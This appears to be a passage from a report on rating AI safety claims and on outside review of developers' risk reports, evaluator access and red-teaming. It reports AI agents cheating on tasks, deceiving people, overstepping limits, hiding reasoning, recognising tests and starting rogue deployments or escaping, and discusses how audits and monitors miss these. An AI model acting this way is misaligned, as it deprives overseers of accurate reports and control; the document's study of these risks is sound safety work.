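For Claim D, the director's page might read: "Caseworkers caught 31 of 40 planted errors, or 77.5% (95% interval 61.5% to 89.2%). The claim requires 80%. The evidence is weak because staff knew about the trial and nobody has repeated it. If the claim is false, more families will receive the wrong amount until somebody notices." The entry for Claim A would describe a worse harm, because once an address has reached a violent former partner, the office can't undo the mistake as it could a wrong payment.

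### How labels mislead

A single label can hide a disagreement between raters. A stricter rater might say that a control without any safeguards shows nothing about subtle faults, and so rate Claim A weak. The office should print both labels with the reason for the difference, which here also identifies the next test to run, rather than make the raters argue until one gives in. Mustafa and colleagues found that asking pairs for a consensus rating did not improve reliability. ICD 203 similarly requires US agencies to tell readers about significant differences between agencies.

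A single label can also combine results that differ. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines the "Medium" rating for persuasion risk in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model's voice was rated low risk, and its text had only "marginally" crossed into medium. Taking the higher of the two was cautious, but anyone who saw only the label would overestimate the risk from the voice. Samadi also wants such reports to make clear whether a result came before or after the developer added safeguards. Otherwise, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it.

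Averages are worse, because they can hide a missing test. Suppose the office scores strong evidence as 3, moderate as 2, weak as 1 and untested as 0. If Claims A, B and C were strong and Claim D untested, the average would be 2.25 and the overall rating would be "moderate", even though nobody would know whether caseworkers catch any wrong letters. GRADE usually avoids this by giving the whole body of evidence the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. By that rule, the office's present case is weak, because the office needs both Claim B and Claim D, and both are weak. Claim C doesn't affect the rating, because the office could go ahead without it.

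Each label needs a date, a version number and a list of the parts of the system it depends on, because old labels are easy to reuse after a system has changed. When the supplier replaces the model, the tests no longer match the conditions of use, so under this scheme every label that depends on the model drops to "weak" until somebody retests. The label for Claim A might stay the same if its evidence concerned only the software that limits which files the assistant can open, and that software did not change.

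The office will also face pressure to upgrade labels. A project manager will notice when a single criterion stands between "weak" and "moderate", and may suggest that it is partly met after all. Medical reviewers have similar freedom in choosing a threshold. Guyatt and colleagues mention one review that rated a study at high risk of bias if it failed a single item, another that required two failures out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two failures reasonable and anything higher questionable, and they want reviewers to state their threshold and give reasons for it. The office should also set its threshold before anyone sees the results.

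Strict rules don't remove the need for judgement. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* says that a GRADE rating should express the raters' considered overall view, and that if it conflicts with their intuition, the rating is wrong. This is reasonable advice for experts with nothing to gain, but it gives somebody with a deadline an easy excuse to follow their intuition instead of the rules. In *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ, one reader complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies.

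A claim's owner can also keep testing until the claim passes. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The office should therefore report every trial. It should also have someone other than the owner assign the label, and allow an upgrade only when a new test justifies it.

### Why a label cannot add information

A result's likelihood ratio, and so its strength as evidence, is the same whether the summary calls it weak or strong.

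A label usually loses information because different results receive the same one. Its likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios of all the results it covers, weighted by how often an acceptable system produces each. Suppose "moderate" covers two results that an acceptable assistant produces equally often. One cuts the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of 3, and the other by a factor of 100. The average of 1/3 and 1/100 is about 0.17, so someone who sees only the label should cut the odds by a factor of about 6. Someone who sees the actual result can use the 3 or the 100. The average can't be more extreme than the most extreme result in the group, so no choice of words or levels can make a label stronger evidence than the strongest result it covers.

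A rater may know something that the tests didn't reveal, for example that the software's file limit failed at another city's office. The rater should add this new evidence to the record, where others can check it, instead of quietly lowering the label.

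## What did outside review of AI developers' safety arguments find?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates a developer's safety argument claim by claim. It is the nearest real equivalent to the benefits office's labels, which nobody has tried in practice. Anthropic had written a report on whether its own models might help bring about a catastrophe, and asked METR to challenge it.

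*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the exercise as practice. Anthropic's policy called for a full argument of this kind once a model passed a capability threshold, which none had yet reached. No release depended on the result, so the pilot can show whether the procedure finds mistakes but not how a developer would respond to one that could hold up a release.

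### The argument under review

The report is mainly about Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model would act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The company calls this sabotage risk. It gave no probability, because it didn't think anyone understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one. Three general claims support the conclusion:

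- Claim 1: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- Claim 2: on complex tasks, Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or otherwise cover its tracks, even when told to.
- Claim 3: Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, an audit before release, monitoring of the model in use, and experience with similar earlier models. The company used this evidence to estimate how much reassurance it had about each of nine possible routes to catastrophe.

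*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the team had hoped to make three independent arguments: that the model was too weak to do serious harm, that it had no harmful goals, and that somebody would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. Models could already do some frightening things if nobody was watching, rare lapses were hard to rule out, and no developer had all the safeguards the third argument required. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims over 60 pages. It called the result a "risk report" because in other industries a safety case tends to mean rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

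The first attempt took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. By the time the report came out on 28 October, Anthropic had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that it didn't cover.

### How the two reviews worked

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to Bowman, the team had the same information as he and his colleagues did, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. It disagreed with some of the report's framing but accepted its conclusion. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews, though they did not endorse every concern, and they published the report with some disagreements unresolved.

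The outside review began on 20 August. Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full report, including passages that it planned to withhold from the public, along with the internal team's draft review, sample data from the audit and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. METR then did four things:

- It sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which its own assessment would depend. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic's researchers knew of nothing else essential for judging what the model could do. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption, and briefly why.
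- It asked for more detail on five topics, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.
- It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. It managed only one interview before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.
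- It compared the public text with the full one and commented on what Anthropic had removed. It considered the redactions justified. Only the withheld details about how the models differed from one another were material to its assessment, and Anthropic added a public description of those at METR's suggestion.

METR rated each main claim on three dimensions: analytical rigour (whether the reasoning supports the claim), adequacy of information (whether the evidence is clear and reasonably complete), and agreement (METR's own view of the claim, based on the report and any other evidence). For the first two, "sufficient" means METR found only minor issues or none. "Non-critical" means it found at least one significant issue that didn't much affect the report's main conclusion, and "critical" means it found an issue bad enough to make it disagree with that conclusion.

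| | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: can't reliably hide its reasoning | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Claim 3: no stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes.

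### Where METR disagreed

The most important disagreement was about what a model can do without written reasoning. Anthropic argued that to hide bad motives, Opus 4 would have to work out how without using its written reasoning, which seemed very unlikely for such an unreliable model. METR replied that hiding them might not require planning, because training could teach a model not to mention certain things, much as a person can learn to avoid a subject without deciding to. Claim 2 covers only complex tasks, and not mentioning something may not be complex.

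This also weakens Claim 3, which depends heavily on the audit. In about 5% of one set of audit conversations, Anthropic had seen clear written signs that Opus 4 suspected a test, and little change in its behaviour when it did. But a model may also be able to learn to recognise tests without written reasoning, so the 5% could be an underestimate. METR still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely in a model this limited.

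METR also found some of the supporting evidence weak. Anthropic cited two trials in which its audit methods caught misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR pointed out that this misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials gave little evidence about whether an audit would catch something rare or subtle. Anthropic also listed the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR considered this barely relevant, since a capable model can be easy to trick.

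### What the challenge changed

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have been dropped. The totals don't show how many were dropped because the developer produced better evidence, and how many because it narrowed a claim or explained itself more clearly.

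The most important correction by far concerned training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning partly to detect misbehaviour. If they also penalise the model in training for reasoning that looks bad, it may learn to leave that reasoning out without behaving any better. In its checklist answers, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

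Anthropic says the mistake came from internal miscommunication that became clear only because of METR's questions. The company revised parts of the report and says METR's work sped up some changes to how it trains its models. Without METR's questions, Anthropic might have kept trusting the written reasoning too much.

The same episode is a reason for caution about the rest of the checklist. An answer apparently given in good faith was wrong, and the error came to light only after a specific follow-up question. METR asked follow-up questions on only five topics, so answers on other topics could contain similar mistakes.

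Writing the safety argument down led to some improvements without a reviewer's help. Bowman recalls that while writing the report, the team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that affected two or three of the nine routes.

### What METR took on trust

Part of Anthropic's safety argument was that Opus 4 resembled its predecessors, but METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much training had scaled up between models. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's checklist answers, so the public has to trust METR's reading of them.

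The single interview doesn't add much. If a well-informed employee would contradict a false answer half the time, one interview without a contradiction would halve the odds that the answer was false. Five independent interviews without a contradiction would cut those odds by a factor of 32, so a few more interviews would have strengthened the evidence with little extra effort.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication but changed nothing. For METR's 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to replace with a right to remove confidential details. A veto could lead to publication bias, but Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had been suppressed.

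### Opus 4.6, and a test that the model might recognise

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR published two reviews, one of the draft it received on 11 February and one of the version Anthropic had revised by 3 March. Readers can therefore see which objections the revision answered. The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

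METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's audit. The audit relied on invented scenarios, and METR expected the model could recognise them as artificial. Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often this happened or how it affected the model's behaviour.

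METR also knew of misbehaviour that the audit had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 had. The comparison is rough, because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. None of the cheating was sabotage, but since the audit missed this mild misbehaviour, it could also have missed something worse.

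The other major objection was about capabilities. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job was a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could do so within three months. Five had at first answered otherwise, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify their answers. METR worried that this might have pressured them to change their minds.

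Anthropic's private answers sometimes eased one concern while raising another. The company told METR that a test of the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws in its method, and that the model was probably less capable of this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

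The ratings became more critical in 2026:

| Review | Claims rated | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Claims with a significant issue of rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 report, February draft | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Section on automated research, updated review | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The table exaggerates the change, because METR's published ratings cover the final draft of the pilot but the pre-revision version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR also renamed its middle rating from "non-critical" to "significant issue(s)", which sounds worse but means much the same.

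### Weeks without a major incident

METR (2026) admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. This track record is legitimate but weak evidence. If an unsafe model had a 10% chance of causing a major incident in its first month, and a safe model had no chance, a month without one would lower a 50% probability that the model was unsafe to about 47%.

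A month with no known incidents may still have had one that nobody noticed. Anthropic did not find a January incident in its own test records until August 2026. Evidence from public use also arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model. If a reviewer needs that evidence to agree with the developer's argument, the argument was weaker on release day than the reviewer's final rating suggests.

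### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

In May 2026 METR published a harsher assessment. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed if it had judged by that evidence alone.

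Most of the problems METR found were in the same survey of 16 employees, whose questions it had now seen. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would have given the same answer as if they had all thought it almost impossible. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write their own percentage.

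The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title and opening line said the answers would help decide whether the model had reached a dangerous capability level, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

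Besides the survey, METR criticized Anthropic for arguing only that the model couldn't fully automate research, because a model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction might still speed up AI progress dangerously. Anthropic had also given no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other sciences. METR wanted to see one, though it thought the assumption was probably right.

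The outside reviewer still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated much of any risky science.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

A review of a developer's argument is limited by what the developer chose to argue. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR announced a different approach, in which it would regularly assess whole companies instead of single models and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

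The first result was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models. METR studied whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

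This finding is less reassuring than "very low but not negligible", but the two are consistent. Anthropic was estimating the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and a minimal rogue deployment that the company soon shuts down is far from a catastrophe.

METR also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, the kind of evidence it had criticised, and drew on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Real incidents are less open to the objection that the model recognised a test, but METR could count only those that someone had noticed and reported.

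METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July fits that expectation, although it happened during a test, not ordinary work inside the company. METR's *Featured Research* lists its later investigation of that incident and its assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### A review with little help from the developer

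Reviewers can find a good deal without inside information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) reports a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, working almost entirely from published documents.

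Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm in this way only if it had both a basic understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then pointed to tests suggesting that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues found that much of Google DeepMind's safety argument was too vague to check. The company hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether anyone had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model.

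The reviewers also disputed Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, citing two counterexamples. DeepMind had inferred from this premise that a harmful model would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes.

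The CrowdStrike case is a good objection because estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, which shows that one approved change can do enormous damage without stealth. Google DeepMind could reply that ordinary oversight is better at stopping deliberate sabotage than honest mistakes. But it would need evidence for this, and Barrett and colleagues found that the premise rested on little more than an analogy with human employees.

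They raise another problem that applies equally to Anthropic. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability soon stops holding, since the developer is working to add abilities. Anthropic's pilot could rely on the fact that Opus 4 became unreliable after tens of minutes of work. Nine months after Opus 4's release, the company's report on Opus 4.6 had replaced this with a vaguer claim about limits on long-term planning.

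### Is agreement a sign of a weak challenge?

METR has examined three of Anthropic's safety arguments and agreed with the main conclusion each time, which could mean the conclusions were accurate. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the pilot's conclusion as unsurprising and expresses no concern that the Claude models of the time posed a catastrophic risk. It predicts that the pilot's methods will stop working once models are clever enough to fool the tests.

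A reviewer's agreement is evidence of safety only if the reviewer would have disagreed about a dangerous model. METR has shown it is willing to criticise, most clearly when it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May. It is harder to know whether METR would recognise a dangerous model, since none of the models in these three reviews is known to have been dangerous in the relevant sense. The conclusions were also easy to accept because their wording was vague. "Very low but not negligible" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so two parties could both accept the phrase even if their risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

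METR's scale makes its agreement with a report look stronger than it is. A flaw in the reasoning counts as "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the report's conclusion. If METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons, even a very poor argument can avoid that rating. METR said in its May review that it would probably have rated some issues critical if it had had no outside evidence and Anthropic had supplied nothing better. A separate rating for how well the report's own evidence supports its conclusion would fix this.

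In March METR questioned whether Anthropic's audit was sensitive enough, and later events have partly supported its doubts. In September Anthropic conceded that its audit of a later model, Mythos 5, had given no warning of severe misbehaviour. This suggests that "uncertain" was a better rating for the audit claim than "agree", though it doesn't show that METR was wrong to accept the conclusion about Opus 4.6.

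Anthropic could test the reviewers by planting an error, as the benefits office could test its challengers. So far, the only examples are accidental errors. METR's questions exposed the mistake about training in 2025. In March 2026, METR wrote that all five employees who had first given worrying answers had changed them after follow-up. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, which METR learned from Anthropic in time for its May review.

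## Who should do the challenging, and what access do they need?

METR needed inside access to find Anthropic's mistake about training pressure, which somebody with an ordinary Claude account could never have found. But METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to do the next review, while an ordinary user would owe the company nothing. Most choices of challenger involve a similar trade-off between access and independence.

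The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts differ a lot.

| Challenger | What it can see | Who pays | Who controls publication | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Nearly everything, including the project's history | Its employer | Its employer | Faults that only insiders know where to look for | Assumptions that everyone there shares, and findings that could hurt a career |
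| Paid contractor | What the contract lists | The client | Usually the client | Known types of flaw | Anything outside the scope |
| Unpaid non-profit reviewer | What the developer agrees to share | Donors | The reviewer, after redactions | Gaps between evidence and conclusion | Facts that nobody mentions to it |
| Government institute | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Harms outside its remit, and models it never receives |
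| Embedded evaluator, who works inside the company | Internal systems, records and some of the staff | Donors or the developer | The evaluator, after redactions, or the developer | Problems in training and monitoring | Whatever is off limits, and habits it has come to share |
| Public exercise or bounty | The product as users see it | The organiser | Usually the organiser | Attacks nobody had thought of | Faults that don't show in the product's replies |

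### Independence of judgement, money and information

A challenger has independent judgement if it can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without worrying about friendships, jobs or future access. It is financially independent if its income doesn't come from the organisation under review. It has independent information if it can collect evidence itself, without relying on what that organisation provides.

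Few challengers are both independent of the developer and well informed about how it built the system. An employee can read almost anything, but she depends on the developer for her salary. A hobbyist attacking the public product can reach his own conclusions, but he knows very little about how it was built.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's funders as individuals, charities and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. A developer therefore can't cut off METR's income, but it can stop giving METR access to its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products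 "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with such staff.

These pressures can affect what the public reads. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two organisations changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They were protecting their access rather than their income, partly for good reasons, but readers would still prefer a report written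 without that pressure.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would often fail this standard. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people they assess. He is probably right while the field is so small, but that doesn't make the ties harmless. It is a reason to use several evaluators with different ties. In METR's favour, it has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

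### What each level of access makes testable

More access is useful only if it bears on the claim under test:

| Access | A developer's claim that it makes testable | A claim about the benefits office's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A known attack no longer works on the product | Hidden text in an upload doesn't produce another applicant's file |
| Safeguards off | The model itself can't help with a serious cyberattack | The software blocks the wrong file even when the model asks for it |
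| Internal documents and records | Training didn't reward the model for hiding its reasoning | The test letters came from files like those that applicants send |
| Staff interviews | People follow the written safety procedure | Caseworkers read each letter before approving it |

When the public version of a model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. Testers have to switch the filter off to find out which, and to learn whether the model would be dangerous if somebody got past the filter. Testing a model without any safeguards still doesn't explain why it behaves as it does. For that, testers may need records of its training.

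The access that evaluators need depends on the claim they are checking, as shown by a pilot that Apollo Research began at OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess. To check that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, Apollo needs training data, the rewards that models received and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). To check that models haven't attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, it needs records of that use. It mainly needs the models to check that strong tests don't elicit subversion. For the claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, it needs the reasoning and the systems that monitor it.

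Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, but it matters who is interviewed. If five of 100 employees know about a serious problem, ten interviewees picked at random would include none of the five about 58% of the time. If the company picks the ten, the chance of missing all five could be far higher, even if nobody intends to hide the problem, because managers tend to suggest people who know the official account well.

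Access also has to last long enough. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four days and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluation, states that 20 business days or more are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

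In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits instead of the planned two days. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had left on schedule, they would have written their report from the incomplete set.

Developers have reason to limit access, because every outsider who holds a copy of their secrets gives attackers another chance to steal them. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public AI models at its expense, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

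### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

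Within a week, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work and that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for evaluators' access or reporting.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations call for evaluators to have editorial control, the access of a highly privileged employee, protection from retaliation, and no other significant business with the developer. Accenture doesn't meet the last condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic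 will pay for its evaluation work directly.

Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company hardware and terms much closer to the pledge. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The published terms of three arrangements differ considerably:

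| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI authorises | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and decides on requests for more access |
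| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material | The same, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic doesn't offer every outside evaluator the terms it gives METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

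*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can see findings that the public can't, but this helps only if the committee is willing to act on them.

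Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can make the refusal public. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

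Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, but employees who believe them will be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

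Even when assessors have wide access, the public may be able to check little of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most useful.

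Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference, Gyges argues, is that a bank can't make its examiners leave.

### Is red-teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues raised this worry in a 2024 paper subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Security theatre means visible precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises differed widely in purpose, method and what the organisers disclosed, and argued that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to security theatre.

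Friedler, Singh and colleagues make a more moderate criticism in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society. They accept that red-teaming is good at identifying certain risks, but because it can't assess a system's safety as a whole, they want impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation alongside it.

The best reply to the charge that these exercises are purely for show is that some lead to changes, as when METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its 2025 report. Defenders can also point out that no law forced OpenAI to give four organisations access. Mowshowitz credits the company for this but insists that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

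These replies answer the charge that red-teaming does nothing, but not the charge that it reassures people too much. One exercise can fix a real fault and still give the public an exaggerated idea of how much scrutiny the system received. METR had to address this problem in its own work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and stresses that METR had no formal arrangements for access.

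Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute each one. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. An organisation can make its red-teaming harder to dismiss as being for show by publishing what the challengers couldn't examine and what it changed in response to their work.

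### Testers whom nobody invited

All these arrangements let the developer choose its challengers. Other researchers can test a public product on their own, but the terms of use often forbid the kinds of prompts red-teaming requires. Researchers who send such prompts risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. They also proposed that developers stop suspending these researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. A legal promise alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer can end a study by closing the researcher's account. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the proposal.

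*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre that passes each report to every developer it might affect. Many attacks work on several companies' models, so a report to one company may leave the others exposed. Sharing reports can also prompt other developers to investigate, as when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records.

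The proposals have had limited success. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to back exempting AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks, because it thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard terms for authorising good-faith AI research, but they protect researchers only where a company adopts them. In its letter in September, the AI Evaluator Forum was still asking for evaluators invited by companies to be protected against retaliatory lawsuits.

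### The people who receive the letters

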